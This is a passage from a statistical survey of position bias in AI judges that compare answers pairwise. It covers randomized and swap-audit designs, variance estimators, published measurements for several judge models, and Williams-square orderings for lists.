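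Putting u first in exactly half of the pairs gives the same estimate as coin flips but can make it more precise. Coin flips can leave the two orders unbalanced, which adds noise to F when one model is better. Suppose the newer model won 79 of the 100 pairs in which it came first and 61 of the 100 in which it came second. The first slot won 79 + 39 = 118 pairs, and a₁ − a₀ is again 0.18, but Neyman's formula for this design gives a standard error of 0.064 instead of 0.070. An auditor who has already flipped coins can get most of this benefit by computing a₁ and a₀ separately, because every assignment with the same number of heads is equally likely.

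### The order-averaged win rate

Most evaluations are run to measure how often a system wins, not to measure position bias, so order is a nuisance. A natural estimand is the system's win rate averaged over both orders. For pair i this is q_i, and q is the average of q_i over all pairs. A script that always shows the system first estimates q + t/2, and one that always shows it second estimates q − t/2.

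*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this gap by comparing 12 systems with GPT-4o-mini on 24 questions, using four judges and both orders. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was smaller, at 7.0 points. A comparison between one system that ran first and another that ran second would be off by the full 8.6 points, while a single system's win rate is off by half as much. Running both systems first would not reliably cancel the bias, because it varied across systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a worst case of 25 points. Only 15.9% of the papers in Anand's audit controlled presentation order.

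Drawing the order at random removes the systematic error and replaces it with noise. For a deterministic judge, the verdict on pair i is W_i(1) or W_i(0) with equal probability, so it always misses q_i by |t_i|/2. Its variance is t_i²/4, and the variance of the system's observed win rate is

(1/n²) Σ t_i²/4.

Consistent pairs therefore add uncertainty to the estimate of position bias, while the uncertainty in the win rate comes from position-decided pairs. If position decides 20% of 200 pairs, the win rate has a standard error of 1.6 points. The textbook formula for a proportion, √(q(1 − q)/n), would give 3.2 points for a system with q = 0.7. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) notes that, in general, intervals built for a random sample of items remain valid for a fixed set if they have a finite-sample proof,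 but are too wide.

Running both orders removes this variance, because the auditor then sees q_i itself. If the judge samples its text, some noise remains. Yagubyan reports that on average 14% of pairwise verdicts changed on a re-run, though that figure may include order effects, since the study randomized the order across trials. Even with this noise, two calls in opposite orders are better than two calls with independently drawn orders, because they reduce the variance for each pair by t_i²/8 and leave the sampling noise the same.

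The order-averaged win rate describes the judge's verdicts, not the systems' quality. A judge that always picks the first slot gives every system a win rate of exactly 50%. *Rotation Is Not Enough* likewise says that order averaging averages a model's preferences without correcting them. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested the benefit of balancing with judges that picked a score from a list of options. With the same number of calls per item, scores from balanced orders correlated detectably better with human scores than scores from a fixed order did in 8 of 12 comparisons. The other four were inconclusive.

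### These pairs or a population of pairs

So far we have treated the n pairs as fixed, so the intervals describe only those pairs. A company that tests a judge on 200 pairs usually wants to know how the judge will behave on the next 20,000. If the 200 are an independent random sample from a large population, the estimate has a second source of error, because another sample would have a different average order effect.

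This second source of variance equals the term that Neyman dropped. *Bridging Finite and Super Population Causal Inference* (Ding, Li and Miratrix, 2017) splits the total variance into a part from the assignment and a part from the sampling. The sampling part is V_t/n, where V_t is the variance of order effects in the population. Adding it cancels the −S_t²/n in Neyman's formula on average, which leaves V₁/n₁ + V₀/n₀. Neyman's estimator is therefore too cautious for the audited pairs and about right for the population. With coin flips, the total variance is (1 − t²)/n, where t now means the population's bias, and 4F(1 − F)/n estimates it. The interval from 0.04 to 0.32 can be used for the bias in the audited pairs or in the population, but using it for the population also requires that the pairs be a random sample from it.

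The standard error of a swap audit depends on whether the target is the win rate on the audited pairs or in the population they came from. With a deterministic judge, the audit gives the order-averaged win rate q on 200 pairs with no error. If q is 0.7 and position decides 20% of pairs, the same number has a standard error of 2.8 points as an estimate for a large population. If the population is a benchmark of 1,000 pairs and the 200 are a random sample from it, the sampling variance is a fifth smaller.

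*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating the questions in an evaluation as a sample from an unseen population, and notes that questions often come in groups. The reading test DROP, for example, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On results from Anthropic's models, the standard error was 0.44 points when Miller treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping. A benchmark drawn from only a few sources is harder to deal with. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* notes that with one source per stratum, it is impossible to estimate from the sample how much sources differ. Neither problem affects a claim about the audited pairs themselves, provided a separate coin flip set the order of each pair, because the variance formula (1 − mean of t_i²)/n holds however similar the pairs are.

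A claim about judges in general requires a sample of judges. When Anand's judges scored single answers under MT-Bench's own instructions, a single judge needed 77 questions to match the reliability of two judges with 30, and could not reach 0.80 with any number of questions. This problem nearly disappeared in the pairwise design, where the judges largely agreed about which systems were better.

### Two designs at the same cost

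An auditor who can pay for C calls can show C pairs once each in a random order, or C/2 pairs in both orders. Let f be the share of pairs whose winner changes in the swap audit, including changes that are due to chance. If the pairs are a random sample and the calls are independent, the variances as estimates for the population are:

| Estimand | C pairs, one random order each | C/2 pairs, both orders |
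|---|---|---|
| Position bias t | (1 − t²)/C | 2(f − t²)/C |
| Order-averaged win rate q | q(1 − q)/C | 2(q(1 − q) − f/4)/C |

With 400 calls, t = 0.1, q = 0.7 and f = 0.2, the standard error of the position bias is 0.050 for single random orders and 0.031 for the swap audit. The standard error of the win rate is 2.3 points for single orders and 2.8 for the swap audit. Someone studying the judge should therefore use the swap audit, and someone ranking systems should usually use the calls on new pairs. The swap audit measures bias more precisely as long as f is below (1 + t²)/2, which is about one half. Single orders measure the win rate more precisely as long as f is below 2q(1 − q), which is 0.42 in this example but only 0.18 for a system that wins 90% of the time.

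The comparison assumes that new pairs are available and cost nothing beyond the call. If there are only 200 pairs, the second call on each should use the other order. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches a similar rule for MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge. Differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance, so its plan is to add new questions first, then new prompt wordings when the questions run out. At large budgets, this roughly halved the error compared with only adding questions.

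Covering every order soon becomes impractical as lists get longer. Five answers have 120 possible orders, and *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which has judges rank five models' responses, draws one random order for each call.

### Blocks, matched pairs and larger units

Fixing the number of pairs in each order stops the better model from landing in the first slot too often overall, but it might still do so among the coding questions. The auditor can prevent this by sorting the pairs into blocks and randomizing separately within each one. The estimate is the average of the block estimates, weighted by block size, and its estimated variance is

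Σ (n_k/n)² (s₁ₖ²/n₁ₖ + s₀ₖ²/n₀ₖ),

where k runs over the blocks. Imagine a consistent judge for which the newer model wins 90 of 100 coding pairs and 50 of 100 essay pairs. The standard error of the estimated bias is 0.071 with coin flips, 0.065 with exactly half of all pairs in each order, and 0.059 with exactly half in each category. Blocks that don't predict the verdicts gain nothing, and in small audits they can slightly reduce precision.

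The formula needs at least two comparisons in each order within every block, but a matched pair has only one. The auditor can still estimate the variance by taking the difference within each matched pair and calculating the variance of these differences across matched pairs. This is surprising because the true variance depends only on what happens within each matched pair. *A First Course in Causal Inference* proves that the estimate is too large on average by an amount that depends on how much the effects differ between matched pairs, and that it is unbiased if the effects are all the same.

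Larger units of randomization cause more serious errors. Suppose 20 raters compare 10 pairs each, and one coin flip per rater decides whether the newer model comes first in all 10. If the newer model wins 90% of the time in either order, a rater who sees it first chooses the first slot 90% of the time, and a rater who sees it second does so 10% of the time. If we score a verdict for the first slot as +1 and a verdict for the second as −1, each rater's average is 0.8 or −0.8 depending on the coin flip, so the standard error is 0.8/√20 = 0.18. Applying the variance formula 4F(1 − F)/n to the 200 verdicts would give a standard error of about 0.07. The correct calculation uses one average per rater and the variance of those 20 averages. A better design would assign exactly 10 raters to each order and compare the newer model's win rate between the two groups, so that only differences between raters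 add noise. Ding and colleagues describe this design as complete randomization applied to clusters. If the auditor draws one order for each of five prompt templates, the calculation likewise uses five averages.

Standard variance estimators require that any two units could receive any combination of treatments, so they don't work for some schedules. *Neymanian inference in randomized experiments* (Chattopadhyay and Imbens, 2024) gives an example with four units and four equally likely assignments, in which the first and third units never receive the same treatment. One of its solutions, which borrows from Fisher, is to fill in each missing outcome by assuming that every unit has the estimated average effect, then compute the variance over the assignments the design allows. With complete randomization and groups of equal size, the result agrees with Neyman's estimator in large samples.

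### Ding's paradox

If order changes no verdict (the sharp null), the average order effect must be zero. Rejecting an average of zero should therefore mean rejecting the sharp null as well. *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (Ding, 2014) shows that the usual tests sometimes reject an average of zero without rejecting the sharp null.

In the 200-pair audit, for example, dividing the estimate of 0.18 by Neyman's standard error gives 2.59, for a p-value of 0.0097. The exact binomial test of the sharp null gives a p-value of 0.013. At the 1% level, the auditor would conclude that the average effect isn't zero but couldn't reject the hypothesis that every effect is zero.

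The paradox arises because the two tests use different variances. Under the sharp null every t_i is zero, so Fisher's test takes the variance of 2F − 1 to be 1/n. Neyman's test uses (1 − (2F − 1)²)/n, which is smaller whenever the estimate isn't zero. A large estimate therefore reduces Neyman's standard error but leaves Fisher's unchanged. Neyman's variance estimator is conservative, but that isn't the cause, and Ding notes that using the true variance would produce the paradox more often. The two results don't contradict each other, because failing to reject the sharp null doesn't establish it. Each test controls false rejections of its own null, and Neyman's has more power.

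Ding simulated 1,000 random assignments of 100 units to two equal groups. In 15 of them, Neyman's test rejected its null hypothesis and Fisher's did not, and the reverse never happened. In an experiment on paper helicopters, 7 of 15 effects on flying time were significant at the 5% level with Neyman's method, and 2 were with Fisher's.

Unequal groups can push the result either way. In large samples, Fisher's variance minus Neyman's is approximately

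(1/n₀ − 1/n₁)(S₁² − S₀²) + t²/n.

If the larger group also has the more variable outcomes, the first term is positive and Fisher's test loses power. In a simulation with groups of 70 and 30, Fisher's test rejected in 0.8% of runs and Neyman's in 7%. If the smaller group has the more variable outcomes, Fisher's test can reject when Neyman's does not. For the judge described earlier, which scores 20 essays from the first slot and 80 from the second, a difference of 0.75 points between the averages gives a p-value of about 0.02 with Fisher's variance and 0.10 with Neyman's. The smaller p-value is evidence only against the sharp null, so an auditor interested in the average score should use Neyman's variance.

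For first-slot wins under fair coins, the exact binomial test is also valid for the weak null, so its p-value is safer for judging whether there is a bias when the two p-values fall on opposite sides of a threshold, as 0.0097 and 0.013 do at 0.01.

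## Experiments that show AI judges pairs in both orders

Most measurements of position bias in AI judges come from swap audits, which show the judge every pair in both orders. With both verdicts on each pair, the auditor can learn a good deal just by counting. But few of these audits randomize anything, so some of their conclusions depend on assumptions about the judge and the system that runs it.

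### The four outcomes of a swap

A pair that the judge sees in both orders can end in one of four ways:

| Outcome over the two orders | Order effect t_i |
|---|---|
| The same answer wins twice | 0 |
| The first slot wins twice | 1 |
| The second slot wins twice | −1 |
| The judge declares a tie in at least one order | 0, ½ or −½ |

A tie counts as half a win for each answer, so in the last row, two ties give an order effect of 0. A single tie gives ½ if the other verdict was for the first slot and −½ if it was for the second.

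Counting the pairs where the winner changes with the order also gives a minimum error rate, provided the judge must name a winner and one answer in each pair really is better. In each of those pairs, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong, so a judge whose winner changes on half of the pairs is wrong in at least a quarter of its verdicts. The true error rate may be higher, since the judge can also pick the worse answer in both orders.

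Other questions need more than a count:

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| On how many audited pairs did the winner change with the order? | Counting |
| Which slot gained from the changes, and by how much? | Counting |
| Would the winner have changed even in the same order? | Repeated identical calls |
| Does an answer's chance of winning depend on its slot? | A test such as McNemar's, if the judge samples its text |
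| Did something other than the order change between the calls? | A random sequence of calls |
| Will other pairs show the same bias? | A random sample of pairs |

Reporting separately how often a judge picks the same slot and how often it picks the same answer shows differences that a single rate can hide. Usami and colleagues gave three judges 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, so a tie was a reasonable verdict. Llama-3.1-8B named a winner in every call and Qwen2.5-14B in 99% of calls. Llama picked the same slot in both orders on 58 pairs and the same answer on two. Qwen2.5-14B picked the same slot on 32 pairs and the same answer on 27, so about half of its verdicts reflected a stable preference for something in the text. The third judge, Qwen2.5-32B, named a winner in 26% of calls and never chose the same answer in both orders.

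### Measurements on close pairs

Shi and colleagues ran the broadest of these audits, in which 15 AI judges compared answers from about 40 models on 22 tasks. They recorded how often a judge picked the same answer in both orders and, when the pick changed, which position the judge favored. Both results varied considerably between judges and between tasks. They depended on the gap in quality between the two answers, but little on the length of the prompt.

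Zarei and colleagues built an audit almost entirely from close pairs. Four language models summarized 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, and a program sent each summary back for revision until it was about a tenth as long as the article. The longer summary won 74% of comparisons without this step and 57% with it. Four judges then compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to name a winner each time. They did this once with the article before the summaries and once with it after them.

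| Judge | Article printed | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Winner changed | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 627 | 12 | 53% | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 86 | 306 | 33% | −0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 128 | 208 | 28% | −0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | after | 122 | 429 | 46% | −0.26 |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 185 | 140 | 27% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 101 | 482 | 49% | −0.32 |
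| GPT-OSS-120b | before | 231 | 71 | 25% | 0.13 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | after | 136 | 148 | 24% | −0.01 |

Swapping the order of the summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs. If one summary in each pair was better, DeepSeek-V3.1 was wrong in at least 27% of its judgments when the article came before the summaries. No layout was best for every judge. Printing the article first nearly removed GPT-5-mini's net bias but gave DeepSeek-V3.1 the largest bias in the table.

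Some of these changes would have happened without a swap. GPT-4o-mini rarely changed its verdict when Zarei and colleagues repeated a prompt, so nearly all of its changes were due to the order. For GPT-OSS-120b, with the article printed last, repeating the prompt changed 15% of verdicts, and swapping the order changed the winner on 21% to 26% of pairs. By the formula in the previous section, its average squared order effect is 0.06 to 0.11, so more than half of the changes seen after swapping were noise.

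The pairs on which a judge changed its winner were only slightly more alike in wording than the others, averaging 0.876 against 0.868 on a similarity scale where identical texts score 1. Zarei and colleagues suggest that a judge that has to name a winner falls back on position when it can't tell which summary is better. This fits the finding by Shi and colleagues about quality gaps, because similar wording is a poor guide to a gap in quality. One serious factual error can separate two nearly identical summaries, while two very different ones can be equally good.

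When a judge was consistent across both orders, its choices rarely contradicted each other. Zarei and colleagues looked at sets of three summaries of the same article where the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. The judge preferred a to b, b to c and c to a in at most 1.7% of these sets. The consistent verdicts seem to follow some real ranking of the texts, though not necessarily the one a human reader would give. However, few sets met this condition. For DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first, only 117 of 800 did.

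A third audit shows how much judges can differ on the same material. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of summaries from SummEval, a collection of news summaries by 16 systems. The source text always came before the two summaries, and the judges answered with a single letter for the first summary, the second summary or a tie. The counts below presumably refer to the study's main set of 1,000 pairs.

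| Judge | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Other inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

On that reading, t is about −0.25 for GPT-4o-mini, −0.03 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 was consistent on fewer than one pair in ten, so averaging its verdicts over the two orders would leave very little information about the summaries. In the audit by Zarei and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second slot when the article came first, but much less strongly. The two studies used different summaries and prompts, and only one allowed ties, so an auditor can't use a bias measured in one evaluation to correct another.

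Zhang and colleagues also summarize each judge's position bias with a parameter β. In their model, the log-odds that answer A beats answer B are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when it comes second, where θ measures how much better A is. β is a quarter of the difference between the two log-odds. Their estimates were −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini, −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Under this model, when two answers are equally good and the judge names a winner, it picks the first one 24%, 45% and 1% of the time, respectively.

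Unlike the swap counts, β depends on this model, which assumes that position shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every pair. The estimates of β may also be too small for strongly biased judges. In a simulation where the true β was 2.0, the estimate settled at 1.40.

### Letting the judge declare a tie

Judges may choose by position when they can't see a difference, so Zarei and colleagues tested whether adding an "Equal" option to the same prompt would help. Judges then picked the same slot in both orders on fewer pairs in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. But many judges declared a tie in one order and named a winner in the other, and counting these pairs as inconsistent too, inconsistency rose in six of the eight combinations. With the article first, GPT-5-mini picked the same slot in both orders on 13% of pairs instead of 27%, but it declared a tie in just one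 order on another 26%.

DeepSeek-V3.1 used the new option to declare a tie on only one of 1,200 pairs when the article came first and on none when it came last. Even so, with the article first, its share of first-slot wins rose from 75.6% to 84.5%, raising t from 0.51 to 0.69. A small change in the prompt's wording can therefore change the size of the bias even if the judge almost never uses the option it adds.

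A longer procedure gave more consistent results. The judge first wrote an analysis of each summary without naming a winner, then compared the two on four criteria, such as coherence and factual consistency, with ties allowed. This reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same criteria with neither the analysis nor the tie option. Much of the improvement came from ties in both orders, which made up 51% to 67% of the results. The same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. That may be the right outcome if most of the summaries are equally good on most criteria, but the study had no human ratings to check this. A judge that always declared a tie would be perfectly consistent but useless for ranking, so an audit that allows ties should also report how often the judge picks the same winner in both orders.

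### Identical answers as a control

An auditor can test a judge by showing it two copies of the same answer. Because the copies are identical, any preference between them must come from their position, their labels or chance. Usami and colleagues call this "dark current", after the small signal that a light sensor gives in darkness.

The content of the copies affects the results. In a first experiment, the three judges mentioned earlier received 40 pairs of copied text, 40 pairs of empty answers and 40 pairs of answers made of blank spaces. All three declared a tie on every pair of copied text. Llama-3.1-8B named a winner on all 80 empty and blank pairs, so its overall rate of 67% for naming a winner does not reflect how it handles ordinary answers.

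A judge can pass this test and still have position bias, because it can call identical texts a tie but rely on position when the texts differ. The same Llama model that tied on all 40 copied texts picked the same slot in both orders on 58 of the 60 pairs with different wording. The control can detect only a bias that appears even between identical texts, so it can't replace the swap audit.

Answers that differ in form but are equally good make a harder control. It is difficult to prove that two pieces of prose are equally good, and Usami and colleagues left out 51 such pairs because no one had checked them independently. They could check computer code, so they wrote 96 small programming tasks, each with two correct programs that looked different and one faulty program, and ran the programs on every permitted input. Three judges then compared the two correct programs in both orders under two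 sets of instructions and declared a tie every time.

Given this result, we can't assume that equal answers always cause position bias. These judges had a precise criterion (which program is correct on more inputs), were told to ignore style, and could declare a tie. The summary judges had to choose a winner on overall quality. Position bias may occur only when the answers differ little and the question gives the judge no clear way to choose between them.

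### Model size and reasoning

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, report much less position bias in large models, and almost none in models that reason at length before answering. They ran all of MMLU, a test of about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions, four times, putting the correct answer in the first slot for every question, then in the second, and so on. They measured bias as the gap in accuracy between the best and worst slots. They also tested smaller samples in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, prompting the model to think step by step.

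| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Largest gap in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 20.1 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 29.5 (Arabic) |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 7.0 (Spanish) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 12.4 (Japanese) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 (Japanese) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 (Chinese) |

In English, step-by-step prompts reduced the gaps for most models, and the smallest model usually had the largest gap. With five worked examples and no reasoning, its gap reached 57 percentage points. Turning on thinking mode made DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy more even across slots, while DeepSeek-V4's was already close to even without it. But larger models did not reliably have small gaps. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 21 points in Chinese, and 8 points in English when the prompt included worked examples with reasoning.

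These results don't apply directly to judging close pairs, because the questions have correct answers that strong models usually know. Suppose a model knows the answer to 96% of the questions and picks the first option on all the others. It scores 100% when the first option is correct and 96% otherwise. The gap is 4 points, even though the model answers by position whenever it is unsure. A small gap can mean that the model has little position bias or that it is rarely unsure.

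In the β model from *BayesJudge*, a judge with the same bias can likewise look almost neutral on easy pairs and badly biased on hard ones. If β is −0.57 and there are no ties, the order effect is −0.52 when the answers are equally good, but only −0.05 when one answer is so much better that an unbiased judge would pick it 98% of the time.

GPT-OSS-120b, a model that reasons before it answers, shows this pattern across three kinds of pairs. In the programming tasks, it picked the correct program every time, in both orders. On 102 benchmark pairs, Usami and colleagues found that under neutral instructions it picked the answer labeled better 94 times in one order and 88 times in the other. On the length-matched summaries, its choice changed with the order on about a quarter of the pairs, although much of that was noise. The comparison is rough because the tests differed in their prompts, the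 amount of reasoning, and whether they allowed ties.

The summary audit also gives mixed support to the claims about size and reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-OSS-120b, and it had the highest rate of changed winners. GPT-OSS-120b, reasoning at a medium setting, had the lowest rates. GPT-5-mini, reasoning at its minimal setting, changed its winner on nearly half of the pairs when the article came last. This fits the idea that reasoning helps, but the models differ in many other ways that could explain the results.

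Having the judge write an analysis first is a closer test of whether reasoning helps, because the model stays the same. When ties were not allowed, this reduced inconsistency in five of eight combinations of judge and layout and increased it in the other three. A direct test would turn one judge's thinking mode on and off for the same close pairs in both orders. Li and colleagues made that comparison, but for questions with correct answers. Until someone does it for close pairs, a judge's size or lengthy reasoning is not a good reason for an auditor to skip the swap.

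### Slots and answers in *The Coin Flip Judge?*

Instead of swapping the two answers, Yagubyan ran 50 trials on each pair, reportedly with the answers in random order. For reasons given in an earlier section, it is doubtful that random orders could have produced the main result, in which the first answer won most trials on 21 of 29 pairs (p = 0.024). The paper's two definitions of A add to the doubt. In the table of position results, A is the answer shown first, but in the discussion of limitations, Response A is the one written by GPT-4o-mini and Response B is the one written by GPT-4o. Both definitions can't hold if the order was random, because GPT-4o's answer would sometimes have come first.

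Yagubyan also warns that GPT-4o-mini may favor its own answers, which could explain part of the 21 wins. That explanation makes sense only if A is a fixed answer, because a random order would cancel out this bias.

The paper also reports "significant position bias" on 24 of the 29 questions, using a binomial test that requires one side to win at least 33 of the 50 trials. Whether this test can separate position from quality depends on what A means.

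If A means the first slot and the order was random, the test is valid, but GPT-4o-mini's choices must have depended very little on the answers. The results in the appendix would mean that it chose the first slot 50 times out of 50 on ten questions, and the second slot every time on another. The full list of results would also mean that swapping the answers changes the winner at least 64% of the time. Zarei and colleagues measured 28% and 46% for the same model, with a lean towards the second slot rather than the first. Their task was different, so this is not proof, but it makes it harder to believe that A means the first slot.

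If A is always GPT-4o-mini's answer, the test only shows that the judge prefers one answer to the other. A judge with no position bias that always recognizes the better answer would pick it in all 50 trials and count as significantly biased. If A was also always shown first, no test on these verdicts can separate the effect of position from that of quality.

The p-value of 0.024 is therefore not good evidence of position bias. A log of which answer came first in each trial would show whether the bias exists, because it would give A's win rate from each slot.

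### A randomized schedule for 102 pairs

Usami and colleagues did randomize, and they describe their sample in detail. Their pairs came from RewardBench 2, the benchmark mentioned above. They chose 102 prompts without looking at any verdicts, 17 from each of six categories, including mathematics and safety. For each prompt, they paired an answer the benchmark labels as better with one it labels as rejected, and the two differed in length by at most 20 words.

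Two judges, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B, ran at temperature zero under two sets of instructions. The neutral instructions asked for the better answer and allowed a tie if the two were about equally good. The strict instructions allowed a winner only if one answer had "a material quality advantage". For each prompt, a judge compared the two answers in both orders under each set of instructions. It also compared the better answer with an exact copy of itself once under each set. Each judge therefore made six calls per prompt, or 612 in total.

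The researchers drew and fixed one random schedule before the first call. It used twelve time blocks, kept the copies apart from the real comparisons, and balanced the sequences of instructions and orders. Since every pair appeared in both orders, the schedule randomized only when each order ran, which guards against bias from changes in the system during the study.

Neither judge named a winner between identical answers in any of its 204 comparisons. For each judge and set of instructions, zero false preferences in 102 comparisons gives an upper limit of 2.9% on the true rate of false preferences, with 95% confidence. This limit comes from treating the prompts as independent draws with the same chance of a false preference, not from the random schedule. Usami and colleagues describe that treatment as a working assumption.

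For the real comparisons, they used the permutation test described earlier. Suppose the judge picked the better answer in the first, second and fourth calls on a prompt but missed it in the third. If the third call used the strict instructions with answer B first, the miss counts against that combination. In a redraw, the miss stays on the third call, but the prompt is assigned another sequence from its group, so the miss may count against the neutral instructions with answer A first.

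The order statistic is the judge's success rate with B first minus its success rate with A first, averaged over the two sets of instructions. The p-value of 0.192 reported earlier for both judges includes Holm's correction, which raises p-values to account for multiple tests, here four. The published values imply that the uncorrected p-value was 0.064 for one judge and between 0.064 and 0.096 for the other. So the study doesn't rule out an average order effect for these judges, and an effect as large as the estimate for Qwen2.5-32B, about 8 percentage points, would matter in many evaluations.

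The clearer result was for Qwen2.5-32B, whose order effect differed by 35 points between the two sets of instructions. It did better with A first under the neutral instructions and with B first under the strict ones. For Qwen3.6-35B, the difference was only 6 points, in the opposite direction, and not significant (p = 0.264).

These success rates count a tie as a miss, so they don't translate directly into position bias. Qwen2.5-32B declared one tie under neutral instructions and 67 under strict ones. If A is always the answer the benchmark labels as better, its results give a t of about 0.10 towards the first slot under neutral instructions. Under strict instructions, t is between −0.05 and −0.21, depending on which order the wrong verdicts came from. The bias would then have changed direction with the instructions, much as it did with the position of the article in the summary audit.

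The test by Usami and colleagues doesn't show that either the order or the instructions were the cause. That conclusion would require assuming that the system stayed stable, calls didn't affect each other, and earlier calls had no lasting influence. The researchers say that the schedule spreads out the effects of time but can't rule out effects of caching, simultaneous requests or earlier responses. They also draw no conclusions about larger or smaller models of the same family.

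One of their other experiments makes carryover and drift less likely. They had earlier run a fixed schedule on a separate set of items, then reran those items in a different, balanced sequence. All 816 valid verdicts stayed the same. This is what one would expect if each verdict depended only on its own prompt, though it doesn't prove that the sequence didn't affect the verdicts on the 102 new pairs.

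They later gave the 102 pairs to two more judges, this time on a fixed schedule, so there is no randomization test for these results:

| Judge | Instructions | Better answer chosen, A first | Better answer chosen, B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | neutral | 96 | 89 |
| Qwen3.8 | strict | 96 | 87 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | neutral | 94 | 88 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | strict | 94 | 83 |

Both judges did better with A first under both sets of instructions. Qwen2.5-32B did so only under neutral instructions, so its reversal under strict ones may be specific to that judge. The other results agree with each other, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they all come from the same 102 pairs.

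## Designs for lists, and what rotation misses

A pair of answers has only two orders, so a swap audit covers both. A list of K items has K! orders, which is 24 for four items, 720 for six and more than 3.6 million for ten. For longer lists, auditors have to choose some of these orders, and their choice determines which order effects cancel in the average and which remain.

With the same number of calls, an auditor can try to balance how often each item fills each slot, how often each item comes before each other item, and how often any two items are neighbours. Chemists and engineers face a similar choice when testing the order in which to add components to a mixture. *Regression Models for Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2021) contrasts models based on a component's absolute position with those based on which component precedes which.

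### Random orders, reversal pairs and rotation

The simplest design draws K orders at random. It balances nothing exactly, but over many lists it favours no item.

In a design with reversal pairs, the auditor draws K/2 random orders and runs each one forwards and backwards. Every item then comes before every other item exactly half the time. But each item appears in each slot equally often only on average, which matters if the judge favours the middle of a list. BAC and its reversal CAB both have A in the middle, so the second call repeats the first call's bias towards A. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026), which averages the effects of climate factors over the orders in which they are added, gives the general condition for pairing to help. Pairing an order with its reversal reduces the variance only if the two results are negatively correlated,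 and can increase it if they are positively correlated.

Rotation, the usual choice for lists, starts from one order and repeatedly moves the first item to the end, so after K calls each of the K items has filled each slot once. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models update their beliefs, uses five rotations instead of all 120 orders of five outcomes, and *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) rotates sets of three statements about an image. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) describe rotation as a practical way to extend their method from pairs to lists. They found that the same judge favoured the earlier item in some pairs and the later item in others, even within one dataset. Rotation can remove such a bias because it balances the slots separately for each list, which a single correction for the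 whole dataset can't do.

Rotating a list of three items gives ABC, BCA and CAB. Each item appears once in each slot, but A comes before B in two of the three orders, B before C in two, and C before A in two. The imbalance gets worse in longer lists, because each item comes before the next one in all but one of the orders, which is five out of six for a list of six items. Rotation also doesn't balance how often items are neighbours. In the four rotations of ABCD, A and B are neighbours three times, and A and C never are.

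### A Williams square for four items

A Williams square balances all three. *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2017) traces these designs to papers that Williams published in 1949 and 1950 about experiments in which each subject receives several treatments in succession. For four items, numbered 0 to 3, one such square is:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
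| First call | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Second call | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Third call | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth call | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Each item appears once in every column, so it takes each position equally often. The order 2310 is 0132 reversed, and 3021 is 1203 reversed, so each item precedes each other item in exactly two orders. The adjacent pairs, read across the rows, are 01, 13, 32, 12, 20, 03, 23, 31, 10, 30, 02 and 21, which cover all twelve ways for one item to directly follow another, once each.

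The same construction works for any even K. The first order is 0, 1, K−1, 2, K−2 and so on, which for six items is 015243. Adding 1 to every number gives the next order, with K−1 going back to 0.

Lists of odd length need twice as many calls, 2K instead of K for a list of K items. Balancing slots requires a multiple of K orders, and balancing precedence requires an even number, so five items need ten orders. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* had judges choose among five scores and used five rotations and their reversals, which balances slots and precedence but not neighbours. Three items need six orders, which is every possible order.

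For even K, half of the rotations, together with the reversals of that half, also make a set of K orders. With four items, these are ABCD, CDAB, DCBA and BADC. The table compares this design with the others for lists of at least four items. "On average" means the balance holds over many random draws but usually not within one list.

| K orders, K even | Slots | Precedence | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
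| Random orders | on average | on average | on average |
| Random reversal pairs | on average | exact | on average |
| Rotation | exact | unbalanced | unbalanced |
| Half of the rotations and their reversals | exact | exact | unbalanced |
| Williams square | exact | exact | exact |

### Precedence cycles

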